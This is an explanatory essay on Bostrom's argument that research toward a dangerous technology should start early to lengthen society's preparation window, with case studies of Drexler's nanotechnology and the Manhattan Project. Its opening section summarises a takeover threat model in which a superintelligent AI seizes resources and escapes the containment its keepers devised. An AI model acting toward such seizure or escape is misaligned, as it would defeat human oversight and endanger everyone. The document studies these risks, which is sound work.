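# Early research on superintelligence and the time society has to prepare

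## The argument in seven steps, and when an earlier start gives more time

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best human minds across nearly all fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped popularize the word with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition, given in the Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom*, is slightly wider and includes any intellect, machine or not, that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and reports that AI researchers now expect it.

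Bostrom thinks that human extinction is a plausible default outcome if a superintelligent system appears. Betz (2017) maps his book's reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. The system would be able to take control of the Earth's resources, including people. Its intelligence would not determine its goals, so it might pursue something of no value to anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so the system would have reason to take them. Bostrom calls the task of preventing this the control problem. He doubts that people could simply contain such a system, since it would probably find ways of acting on the world that its keepers had missed. He therefore puts his hope in shaping its motives. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about what states may do to one another on the way to superintelligence, even war between great powers.

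Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It may be slow or fast. A fast takeoff would leave little chance to correct mistakes during it, so most of what protects people would have to exist beforehand. "Preparation" here means whatever leaves society better placed when the technology arrives, including law, institutions, agreements between states and public understanding as well as safety research. "Arrival" is when the technology first works well enough to pose its main risks.

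The early-start argument is that even people who fear superintelligence should want work on it to start early, rather than late or never. Society will not prepare in earnest until somebody is seriously trying to build superintelligence, and an attempt that begins early will go slowly, so starting early gives society more time to prepare.

### The seven steps

On page 239 of his book, Bostrom sets out the argument as a template for any dangerous technology X. He found an instance in Eric Drexler's writings, where X is molecular nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule. The steps are paraphrased below.

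1. X carries great risks.
2. Lowering those risks takes a period of serious preparation.
3. That preparation will start only when large parts of society regard X as a real prospect.
4. Large parts of society will regard X as a real prospect only when a big research effort to build it is in progress.
5. The sooner a serious research effort starts, the longer it needs to produce X, because it starts with poorer enabling technologies.
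6. An earlier start therefore gives a longer period of serious preparation, and so a greater reduction of the risks.
7. Somebody should therefore start a serious research effort toward X at once.

Enabling technologies are the tools that a project needs but does not create, such as fast chips for AI. A "serious research effort" is a large, funded attempt to build X. Speculation about X does not count, and neither do studies of its consequences, such as Bostrom's book. According to step 4, only a serious research effort can make society take X seriously. If a book or a public campaign could also do so, step 4 would be false, and nobody would need to start building X to raise the alarm.

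In this argument, the size of the danger is a reason to start now, although it looks like a reason to go slowly or stop. Bostrom does not endorse the argument. He presents it as an example of a kind of strategic reasoning that he regards with some suspicion, and he adds in an endnote that the argument as written lacks some premises.

### The premises that are missing

Betz supplies one of the missing premises, that more time to prepare is better. Without it, a longer period of preparation gives no reason to do anything. The premise can fail. Further preparation may eventually add little, or people who prepare early may commit to a mistaken view of the technology and write rules for a machine that nobody builds.

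The word "only" in steps 3 and 4 leaves a less visible gap in the argument. Preparation can't begin until certain conditions are met, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that it will begin. Someone who sees a doctor only when in pain may be in pain for years and still not go. So the argument also assumes that a large research effort will persuade broad parts of society that X is coming, and that those people will then prepare rather than do nothing or join the race to build it.

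The argument also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If nobody would ever have tried to build X, an early effort creates the very danger it is supposed to warn about. A supporter of the argument must therefore assume that someone will build X sooner or later. Bostrom discusses a general form of this assumption, the technological completion conjecture, according to which people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, so long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease. He points out that someone who accepts the conjecture can still care about when a technology appears, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also observes that scientists often protest that cutting a field's funding is futile because others will do the work anyway, but hardly ever say that increasing it is futile for the same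 reason.

The last step also goes from "this would reduce the risks" to "somebody should do this". That follows only if the early effort does no other harm large enough to cancel the gain, and if there is no less harmful way to rouse society. A contributor to *Superintelligence 27*, the record of a 2015 session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested one such way. Robotics is fairly low in risk, but the public associates it with dangerous AI, so visible progress in robotics might make people take the danger seriously without bringing superintelligence much nearer. The same contributor noted that wider awareness may increase the number of small AI projects whose developers care less about safety, so it is not clear that more attention is always good. This difficulty applies to the early-start argument too.

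Finally, the premises do not support the words "at once". If starting in 2010 is better than starting in 2030, it does not follow that starting in 1990 would have been better still. Betz leaves "immediately" out of his version of the conclusion and claims only that a serious research effort should begin.

### Calendar time and the preparation window

"More time to prepare" can mean more time before superintelligence arrives, or a longer preparation window, which is the time between the start of serious preparation and that arrival. Starting research early can bring superintelligence sooner and still lengthen the preparation window.

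Suppose that preparation starts in the same year as research. Call that year s, and call the year of arrival A(s), since it depends on when research starts. The window is then

W(s) = A(s) − s.

If research starts one year earlier, the window changes by

W(s − 1) − W(s) = 1 − [A(s) − A(s − 1)].

The expression in square brackets is the number of years by which starting a year earlier brings arrival forward. If that number is less than one, the window grows. If it is exactly one, the whole process happens a year earlier and the window stays the same length. If it is more than one, the window shrinks.

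Step 5 amounts to this condition. Bostrom writes there that early research takes longer to deliver, meaning longer from when that research begins. X can still arrive sooner than it otherwise would have, and in most cases we should expect it to.

An extra year of research would bring arrival forward by less than a year, mostly because AI also depends on enabling technologies. If chips improve at a pace that AI researchers do not control, a team that starts twenty years early may spend much of that time waiting for machines fast enough to run its ideas. In the extreme case, the enabling technologies alone determine the date of arrival, so each year of earlier research adds a full year to the window. A late start may instead face what Bostrom calls a hardware overhang, in which enough computing power already exists when a new AI method appears for its makers to scale it up at once.

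As a hypothetical example, if research starts in 2030 and takes 15 years, the technology arrives in 2045. If it starts in 2010 with worse tools and takes 30 years, the technology arrives in 2040.

| Case | Research starts | Preparation starts | Arrival | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late start | 2030 | 2030 | 2045 | 15 years |
| Early start, slow progress | 2010 | 2010 | 2040 | 30 years |
| Late start, but society prepares for other reasons | 2030 | 2015 | 2045 | 30 years |
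| Early start that sets off a race | 2010 | 2010 | 2022 | 12 years |

The slow early start gives a window of 30 years, compared with 15 for the late start, although the technology arrives five years sooner. Counting from 2010, society has 30 years left instead of 35, a loss of five years. But if society would waste every year before serious research starts, the slow early start gives it 15 more years to prepare.

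That gain disappears if society would have started to prepare in 2015 whatever the researchers did, perhaps because of a persuasive book or an accident with a weaker system. The late start then also gives a window of 30 years. If the other trigger had come in 2012, the late start would have given 33 years against 30, and the early effort would have made things worse. In each case, the gain from starting early is the number of years by which it brings preparation forward minus the number by which it brings arrival forward. This is 20 − 5 = 15 years with no other trigger, and 5 − 5 = 0 with a trigger in 2015.

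The race is the worst case in the table. The early effort attracts rivals and money, the money pays for better tools, and the work takes only 12 years. Preparation begins 20 years earlier, but superintelligence arrives 23 years earlier, so the window falls from 15 years to 12. Only step 5 rules this out, because it assumes that the level of the enabling technologies determines how long research takes, when competition can determine it too.

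Two of the premises are in tension. Early research is slow because its tools are poor, but poor tools also produce unimpressive results that alarm no one. Suppose the effort that starts in 2010 produces so little that society takes notice only in 2030. The technology still arrives in 2040, so society has 10 years to prepare, compared with 15 under the late start. In this example, the early start gives society more time only if it reacts less than 15 years after the research begins. The argument works best for a technology whose first stages are slow but striking, and it is not obvious how often that happens.

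Betz presents the argument as an objection to slowing the development of superintelligence. That is fair before any serious research exists. Once research and preparation have both begun, though, the start of the window is in the past, and every year of delay in arrival adds a year to the window. The seven steps therefore don't support speed after the start, and someone who accepts the early-start argument and cares about the length of the window should want research to begin early and then go slowly.

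### What the years are worth

A longer window is valuable only for its results. Bostrom uses "preparedness" to mean how well placed humanity is when the danger comes, regardless of how much effort or time went into preparing. A government could spend 30 years on committees and be no safer. Society might also become better prepared through changes made for other reasons, such as better relations between states.

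He reaches this view by separating two sorts of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts, as the risk of an asteroid strike grows with each further century of exposure. A step risk belongs to a single transition. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thinks the creation of superintelligence may be a step risk if takeoff is fast. In that case, the pace of the years beforehand matters mainly because it affects the condition people are in when they reach the transition. He also imagines a device that speeds up everything in the world equally, and observes that it would change nothing because all relative speeds would stay the same. Only relative speeds matter, above all the speed of preparation compared with the speed of the research.

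In Bostrom's account, the value of an extra year depends on the kind of problem people are preparing for. Some problems can be solved only through accumulated experience. He imagines a future weapon that would give any later war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin. The remedy would be to learn to live without war before the weapon exists, and that takes generations. Cleverer people might not learn it much faster. For such a problem, the number of years is nearly all that matters, so 30 years of preparation are worth far more than 15.

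Other problems are solved by insight, and Bostrom includes the control problem among these because nobody can practise on an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself very rapidly) before it happens, and because he expects the solution to come mostly from foresight and theory. The length of time then matters little in itself compared with how much progress people have made on the problem when the explosion comes, and how able the people are who must apply that progress. He therefore views raising human intelligence favourably, even though it would probably bring superintelligence sooner. People would do the same amount of thinking in fewer years, and he expects better thinkers to benefit work on the control problem more than AI research.

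Superintelligence seems to pose problems of both kinds. Treaties, regulators and public understanding develop through experience, so they benefit from a long window. An early start helps the technical work only if it gets good people working on control and gives them something to work on. Bostrom expected trial and error to play a small part in that work, but since then safety researchers have done a great deal of it by experimenting on existing AI models. To the extent that they need such models, a year of preparation near the end of the window is more useful than a year at the beginning, and the years an early start adds are the less useful ones.

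### Whether it is bad to hasten arrival

An early start usually makes superintelligence arrive somewhat sooner, so the argument also depends on how bad that is. Bostrom's answer varies with whose interests count. From what he calls the impersonal perspective, which weighs all present and future generations equally, he judges that hastening machine intelligence is probably bad. It leaves less time to solve the control problem, which people had only recently recognised when he was writing, and less time for civilisation to mature in other ways. He thinks a delay would add little risk, because an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely during ten years with technology held at its present level.

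Bostrom says that the case is no "slam dunk". Superintelligence could remove many other dangers, so if those were very large there would be reason to hurry. He also sees a possible case for getting superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, even if superintelligence is the more dangerous of the two, because a well-made superintelligence would reduce the risks of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce the risks of superintelligence.

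In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei gives a reason to think that Bostrom underrates dangers other than superintelligence. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have found no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. At least one step between a bare star and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to pass. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway superintelligence, because a machine that spread through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. More likely, something else destroys civilisations before they build a superintelligence. The conclusion rests on a disputed way of reasoning from one's own existence, and some of the group replied that a machine could destroy its makers and then not spread. Anyone who does accept the conclusion has less reason to think that delaying superintelligence would do little harm.

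The case for speed becomes stronger if we count only the interests of people who are already alive or who will exist whatever policy the world adopts. Most people now living will die within the century unless some advanced technology saves them, and superintelligence might provide it. The notes to the same session add that once society has a fair chance of greatly extending life by other means, people now living have much to lose from a catastrophe and should become cautious too.

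None of this directly refutes the early-start argument. When Bostrom compares earlier and later arrival, he mostly assumes that preparation continues regardless, whereas in steps 3 and 4 it waits for the research. In the example of slow progress, the early start loses five years of calendar time but gains 15 years of serious preparation. Even someone who shares all of Bostrom's worries about haste might accept that exchange if preparation does wait for research. If it doesn't, it is simpler to fund preparation directly. Doing so also fits Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which says that society should slow technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it.

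### Second-guessing and the objection from candour

Bostrom uses the seven steps to illustrate what he calls second-guessing arguments. Someone who uses such an argument treats other people as irrational and plays on their biases, hoping to get a more competent response than an honest case would produce. A researcher does something like this when they start building a dangerous technology because the public will not listen to warnings about it.

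Bostrom also gives a related argument for welcoming small and medium-sized catastrophes, though he calls the idea callous. These hurt people but leave civilisation standing, and they may frighten society into taking precautions against a disaster it would not survive, much as an inoculation prepares the body for a disease. Unlike early research, a catastrophe may give society more time to prepare by making it start sooner without bringing the technology any nearer, but people are harmed in the process. The argument also has the same gap in steps 3 and 4, because a frightened society may take the wrong precautions, or forget.

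Arguments of this type raise a practical doubt and a moral one. The practical doubt is that nobody can foresee what a message or a project will do once politicians, journalists and rivals get hold of it. Bostrom grants much of this but does not think it decisive, because a strategist could look closely at the near and fairly predictable effects of an act and treat everything beyond them as random. The moral doubt seems to trouble him more. He writes that trying to outwit others, if practised without restraint, would "kill candor". When everyone does it, the efforts mostly cancel out, and people find it harder to learn what others believe and to be trusted themselves.

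The mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Claes Strannegård on projects whose ultimate aim was artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human abilities, but he also believed that slower progress toward it would in most cases be safer. In *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, Häggström (2014) asks whether he was lowering humanity's chances for the sake of work he enjoyed. He quotes the seven steps as a defence he might use, but declines to rely on them. Such strategic thinking makes him very uneasy. If everybody says only what serves a strategy, he argues, "we can no longer see what anyone actually thinks is right". One of his readers replied that public debate was already in that state.

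The objection from candour applies to a researcher who hides the motive, or who builds something mainly because it will frighten people. The proposal to advance robotics is open to it for the same reason, and its author conceded that the plan came close to lying. A researcher could avoid the objection by announcing openly that the project is meant in part as a warning. The argument also does not require society to be irrational. Most speculative technologies never appear, so it can be sensible to hold back large sums until somebody is seriously trying to build one. A large research effort is then honest evidence that the prospect is real.

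Häggström defends his work on general AI by arguing that what matters is the ratio between the speed of progress toward general AI and the speed of progress on the control problem. Very few AI researchers cared about control in 2014. By working in the field, he added one who did, and he might persuade others. He cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, whose intuition was that any harm from speeding up such technologies is likely to be small compared with the benefit of having people in a position to influence how they develop. Häggström admits that he may be deluding himself, and that his two papers on general AI contain no work on the control problem.

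## Molecular nanotechnology, for which the argument was first made

The central machine in Drexler's nanotechnology is the assembler. *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes it as a molecular machine that people could program to build almost any molecular structure from simpler chemicals, much as a computer-driven workshop makes parts from a design file. Drexler took living cells as evidence that such machines are possible. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules in the order specified by a strand of RNA, and Drexler expected engineers to build more general machines of the same kind.

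A single assembler would take far too long to make anything big enough to use. Keiper (2003) explains in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* that Drexler's scheme needed many millions of assemblers, so they had to be able to copy themselves. If copying took a thousand seconds, one assembler would become about 69 billion in ten hours. Drexler imagined a vat of assemblers that, given fuel, raw materials and a "seed" containing the plans, would grow a rocket engine in less than a day.

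Assemblers were also frightening because they could copy themselves. In 1986 Drexler warned of replicators that escape by accident and multiply in the wild, consuming living things, a scenario popularly called "grey goo". Four years later he thought that he had misplaced the danger. A replicator designed for a vat of special chemicals could no more survive outside it by mistake than a car could start refuelling itself from tree sap. He still called abuse an enormous problem. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject around 2015, says that factories able to make more factories from common materials would let a state, or even a small group, produce new weapons cheaply and in great numbers. It adds that states might race for the technology, or use force to keep it from a rival.

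Drexler expected assemblers to arrive abruptly, and he wrote that society could not wait for a fatal error before deciding what to do. He wanted "active shields", defensive systems with built-in limits on their use for attack, to be ready before the weapons.

### Drexler's two positions

The 1986 text does not contain the early-start argument, and the preparation it calls for does not require anyone to begin building an assembler. In its last chapter, Drexler predicts that the coming breakthroughs will become steadily more obvious and will eventually "seize public attention", which guarantees at least some foresight. But he thinks the public will then adopt whatever policy ideas are in circulation, and bad ones may stick as firmly as good ones, so he wants people to work out sound ideas beforehand. He calls for public education and careful discussion "right now", and for work on new institutions,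 since these take years to develop. These include the fact forum, a refereed debate in which experts try to settle a disputed technical question, and a hypertext publishing system, something like the later World Wide Web but with better links from a claim to its critics.

In an afterword dated 1990, Drexler complains that some people take him for a promoter of nanotechnology, when he wants to promote understanding of it. Still, he has come to believe that serious development should start soon, because "serious debate will start with those serious efforts". An early effort would also have poorer tools and make slower progress, giving the public longer to consider the consequences.

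Bostrom expanded these few sentences into the seven steps. Drexler came to this view by changing his mind, but Bostrom cites the sentences under 1986, the date of the first edition, so a reader could easily think Drexler had held it from the beginning.

The two positions differ on what makes the public take notice: the approach of the breakthroughs in the 1986 position, or the effort to produce them in the 1990 one. This difference determines whether starting research early helps at all. If people take notice only five years before the first assembler works, because the results are easy to ignore until then, they have five years to prepare whether research began in 1990 or in 2020.

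Drexler does not say what changed his mind, and the afterword contains some evidence for his older view. He reports a Stanford course so popular that the last student climbed in through a window, invitations from leading universities and corporate laboratories, and a first major conference in October 1989. This happened without any large attempt to build an assembler. Presumably he did not count this interest as serious public debate.

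Drexler also had a reason to hurry. William DeGrado and colleagues at Du Pont had designed a protein from scratch in 1988, researchers at IBM had begun to alter single molecules, and progress had been faster than his book suggested. If the tools were improving anyway, each year of waiting would make the eventual effort quicker. Drexler assumed that the effort would come, and in the 1986 text he had already treated nanotechnology as inevitable and called local attempts to stop it futile.

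### Debate before any large programme

Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, when his book came out. It describes its original purpose as securing the benefits of the new technologies while avoiding harm from malice, carelessness or unintended effects. This work, which is preparation in the sense used here, began 14 years before any government had a national nanotechnology programme.

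The early discussion included skeptics. In the summer issue of the *Whole Earth Review*, Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy (1990) covered both the technical dispute and the first conference on the issues it raised. Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist, attacked the technical basis of Drexler's ideas, Drexler answered, and each then wrote once more.

So people can debate a technology that nobody is seriously trying to build. But the argument for starting early is about large parts of society, and only a small circle of people debated nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy found that even in 2013 the Foresight Institute had a yearly revenue of only about $814,000. The debate produced no law or regulator in these years. Up to 1999, events fitted Drexler's prediction reasonably well.

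### The national programme and what it paid for

The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), traces the US programme to November 1996, when staff from several agencies began meeting to discuss their work on very small structures. They had a draft plan by August 1999, and in 2000 President Clinton asked Congress to fund a National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the first national programme of its kind. Congress provided $464 million for fiscal year 2001. Annual funding passed $1 billion in 2005 and peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010. The *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* puts the total since 2001, including the 2025 request, at more than $45 billion.

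This was a serious research effort, but it did not aim to build assemblers. The NNI's definition of nanotechnology covers any work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, a scale at which familiar materials often behave unusually. By 2003 companies were putting nanoparticles into sunscreen, stain-resistant clothing and anti-fogging glass. Keiper describes two fields that share a name, one that would improve a person's eyeshadow and another that would replace the person's face. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, recalls that many scientists were already studying small particles and thin coatings, and that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology.

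The case is more informative because two technologies shared a name. From 2000, funding went to one while the greatest fears concerned the other, so we can see which technology the debate followed.

### What people debated

The best-known warning came in April 2000, between the announcement of the NNI and its first funding. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics mainly because their products might copy themselves, and he proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research. The date gives Drexler little support, because Joy traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and to what he read afterwards, and no agency had budgeted for the assemblers he worried about. In 2002 Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey*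 introduced a much larger audience to the idea of swarms of tiny machines.

Meanwhile, scientists argued about whether assemblers were possible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, told a congressional subcommittee in 1999 that Drexler's nanotechnology would "always remain a fantasy". In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and would stick to them. Drexler replied that if atomically precise structures were unfeasible, life would be too. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), published on 1 December 2003, presents their exchange on whether such devices are physically possible. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

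Very little of this exchange helped anyone prepare. People who think a machine is impossible have no reason to discuss how to regulate it, and the argument about feasibility drew attention that might have gone to the machine's consequences. Open Philanthropy later faced the same obstacle when it considered funding research on policy toward assembler-like technology. It judged that such work might have little effect until experts agreed more about whether and when the technology could exist. A funder that reasons this way behaves much as described in step 3.

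Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The House of Representatives had passed it by 405 votes to 19 and the Senate unanimously. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It also required research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, with public discussions such as citizens' panels. An American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center, also provided for in the act, was to study nanotechnology's effects on society and recommend how to deal with them.

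Some of the law's clauses concern machines that nobody was being paid to build. Congress ordered a study of whether the country needed standards or guidelines for matters including self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defensive technologies. It also required attention to the use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", eleven years before Bostrom's book. These clauses are evidence against a strict reading of step 4, because legislators took at least formal notice of both dangers without a large project to produce either. However, the law's main purpose was to fund research, and legislators might never have had occasion to address these dangers without it. The law also lists faster deployment and American leadership among the programme's tasks, so it strengthened both the competition and the preparation.

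In 2004 the Royal Society (Britain's academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report that dealt mostly with nanotechnology as it then existed. They recommended, for example, that regulators treat a known chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance. Open Philanthropy found only two pages in the report on ideas like Drexler's. In those pages, the academies say they had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and no interest from mainstream science or industry in developing them.

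Nanoparticles had their own opponents by this time. The Congressional Research Service describes groups that thought the government was promoting nanotechnology without enough research into its effects on health and the environment. At least one of these groups wanted a moratorium on research and on new products containing synthetic nanoparticles. In 2014 a committee of the European Parliament backed a draft report that proposed a moratorium on nanomaterials in food.

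| Year | NNI funding that fiscal year | Event | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | None | *Engines of Creation* | Assemblers |
| 2000 | None yet | Joy's essay | Self-replicating technologies |
| 2003 | $760 million | Drexler–Smalley exchange | Whether assemblers are possible |
| 2003 | $760 million | US research act | Research funding, with clauses on social effects |
| 2004 | $989 million | Royal Society report | Existing nanotechnology, especially nanoparticles |
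| 2014 | $1.57 billion | European Parliament committee vote | Nanomaterials in food |

A book started the public debate, and an essay and a novel spread it. The debate centred on what people feared and began without funding, while institutions worked on what governments funded and companies sold. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* page, nearly $650 million went to research on environment, health and safety between 2005 and about 2012, and more than $350 million to education and to research on ethical, legal and social questions. Together these made up roughly 7 percent of the programme's spending in those years. Very little of the work concerned assemblers. Open Philanthropy's sources said that academics who studied the ethics and law of nanotechnology mostly wrote about nanomaterials.

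If preparation means money, staff and rules, it did come with a serious research effort, much as Drexler predicted. But that preparation was for the technology being developed and did not extend to the one he feared, which belonged to a neighbouring field with the same name.

### How assemblers became a taboo subject

In the United States, by Drexler's account, the programme made assemblers harder to discuss. He writes that molecular manufacturing, his later name for the technology, was "a taboo subject for a decade". Popular culture had turned the replicators of his 1986 book into "nanobots", bug-like machines that would inevitably run wild and eat the world. Researchers who worked on particles and coatings could not produce what the public now expected of nanotechnology, and they did not want to be blamed for the dangers it imagined. The simplest response was to call all of it nonsense,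 and this became the agreed view among those who ran and funded the field. According to Drexler, the founders of the NNI avoided inviting any speaker, funding any work or publishing anything on their website that might suggest the idea deserved consideration.

Drexler is not neutral, but Keiper gave a similar explanation at the time, in 2003. He thought mainstream researchers feared that talk of great promise and great danger would make their own modest work seem fanciful or dangerous. Keiper sympathizes with Drexler, though, and "taboo" may be too strong a word for a subject that Congress wrote into law. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, gave a less political explanation for the neglect when he told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard.

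Even a milder version of the story is a problem for the early-start argument, which treats a large research effort as a sign that a danger is real. A large effort also employs people whose grants and reputations suffer if the public becomes frightened, and legislators consult these same people as experts. The effect might be weaker in a programme that openly aimed at the dangerous technology, since its members could not call their own goal impossible, though they could still call it safe.

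Drexler believes the mood improved after his exchange with Smalley. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed his calculations as part of an evaluation that Congress had ordered. Open Philanthropy reports that the committee identified no specific error in them, but did not think anyone could reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would achieve. The committee recommended funding experiments that might help settle the matter. About nine years later, Open Philanthropy still found no focused effort to develop the technology. MIT Technology Review describes a speech in which Drexler deplored the lack of serious research and joked that no agency had ever turned him down for a federal grant because he had never applied for one.

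### Forty years without an assembler

Experimenters can now carry out some of the operations that an assembler would need. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, reports adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it at chosen positions. The team used a form of scanning tunnelling microscopy, a technique that can sense and move single atoms, with specially designed molecules as tools. A survey of this work in *Mechanosynthesis*, a newsletter from Biostasis, points out that the experiments establish a small but growing set of repeatable operations and do not amount to a molecular assembler. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) requests $1.45 billion for a programme whose examples of nanotechnology are still things like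 flexible electronics, window coatings and better chips.

The history cannot test the second half of Drexler's argument, that an early effort makes slow progress and leaves more time, because nobody made the effort, early or late. It is not strong evidence for the first half either. There was no large project to build assemblers and little official preparation for them, as he would have predicted, but both may have the same cause. Most scientists thought assemblers were impossible or very distant, and that alone would have discouraged both building and preparing for them.

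Doing nothing has also turned out well so far. A large project in 1990 might have started a useful debate, but it might also have produced the weapons that Drexler feared or drawn other countries into a race. No such project took place, and the world has had more than three decades without assemblers. Those years count as a gain from delay only if an early project could have succeeded. If assemblers are impossible, the project would have wasted its money and the public would have prepared needlessly.

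The enabling technologies kept advancing. Drexler writes that by 2006 the computing power available for molecular design had grown 10,000-fold, and engineers could design and make a new protein in weeks and a DNA structure of a million atoms in a single working day. A project begun now would start from a far better position than one begun in 1990 and, by his reasoning, would leave less time for debate. It also might not cost much. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years, less than 1 percent of what the NNI spent in its first fifteen years, would significantly enlarge the field.

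Estimates of how long success would take vary widely. Around 2015, Drexler and one other advocate told Open Philanthropy that a well-funded effort with an agreed plan might reach a dangerous or transformative form of the technology within a decade. The other three experts interviewed expected it to take longer. The interviewees thought a sudden advance was very unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a government built the technology in a secret "Manhattan Project". They disagreed about how plausible such a project was.

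## The atomic bomb, built in secret and in a race

Unlike assemblers, the atomic bomb was the object of a very large effort, the American Manhattan Project. It is therefore evidence about whether such an effort makes society take a danger seriously, and about how fast an effort goes when it starts with poor tools. The project did not make society take the danger seriously, and it sped up after a slow beginning.

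In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If each split nucleus also releases two or more neutrons, these can split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which can run slowly enough to drive a power station or fast enough to explode. A bomb needs concentrated fissile material, either uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from the common form of uranium.

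### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy in science and thought his reaction unworkable, which it was at the time. Szilard had expected this response, writing that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". His complaint was close to step 3 of the early-start argument.

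After the discovery of fission he tried again. On 31 March 1939 Szilard and his colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled the French team led by Frédéric Joliot with a plan. Authors would go on sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold off printing them. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and the main American groups agreed to it. Joliot refused. He believed in open science, he needed credit for his discoveries to raise money, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees. A mistaken American press release had also led his team to think that the main facts were already leaking out. (The US government's own account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives a simpler reason, that one American letter had appeared in a journal before all the Americans had joined.)

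On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission in a short article in *Nature*. Physicists in Britain and Germany decided to alert their governments, and Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Governments therefore took the prospect seriously before any country had a large project, which is evidence against step 4. But this gives little reason to hope that attention brings preparation, because these governments responded by investigating whether they could build the bomb themselves.

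Szilard's idea succeeded a year later, as German armies overran France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee withheld the sensitive ones. By then, Enrico Fermi had reluctantly agreed not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it, and never obtained enough heavy water, the rare substitute they chose. Secrecy therefore did some good, which its critics have to weigh against its effect on preparation.

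### Three slow years and three and a half fast ones

| Date | Work on the bomb | Preparation for it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Discovery of fission | None |
| Spring 1939 | French and American teams measure the neutrons | Szilard's plan for secrecy fails |
| February 1940 | First US government money, $6,000 | Journals start to withhold papers a few months later |
| Late 1941 | Sixteen small projects, then a decision to expand | President Roosevelt discusses postwar control once, in October |
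| Mid-1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production | None |
| Summer 1944 | Staff peaks at 125,310 in June, spending at $111 million in August | Bohr's memorandum; first plans by Chicago scientists |
| September 1944 | Construction largely over, plants running | Bush and Conant propose international control |
| May–June 1945 | Final work on the first bombs | Interim Committee; Franck Report |
| July–August 1945 | Test on 16 July; attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August | The public learns of the project |
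| 1946 | Production continues | Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans |

The early work went slowly, as we would expect from step 5. By November 1941 the government had approved only about $300,000 for uranium research. The Smyth Report compares this with several million dollars for a single laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the first American committees also kept so much secret from one another that they could make little progress.

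But these years were slow mainly because the effort was small, and the argument is not for a small effort. In *Fermi and Szilard*, Byers dates the beginning of the Anglo-American bomb project to late 1941, after a British memorandum on the bomb had reached American physicists. If the serious research effort began then, it had no slow phase and took about three and a half years to produce a bomb.

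Fear of Germany was the main reason for the project's pace. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt in March 1942 that "we may be engaged in a race". In the same sentence of the *Bush-FDR Letter* (1942), he admitted that he had no indication of the enemy's progress and had taken no definite steps to find out. It was reasonable to guess that there was a race, but nobody had checked before the spending began.

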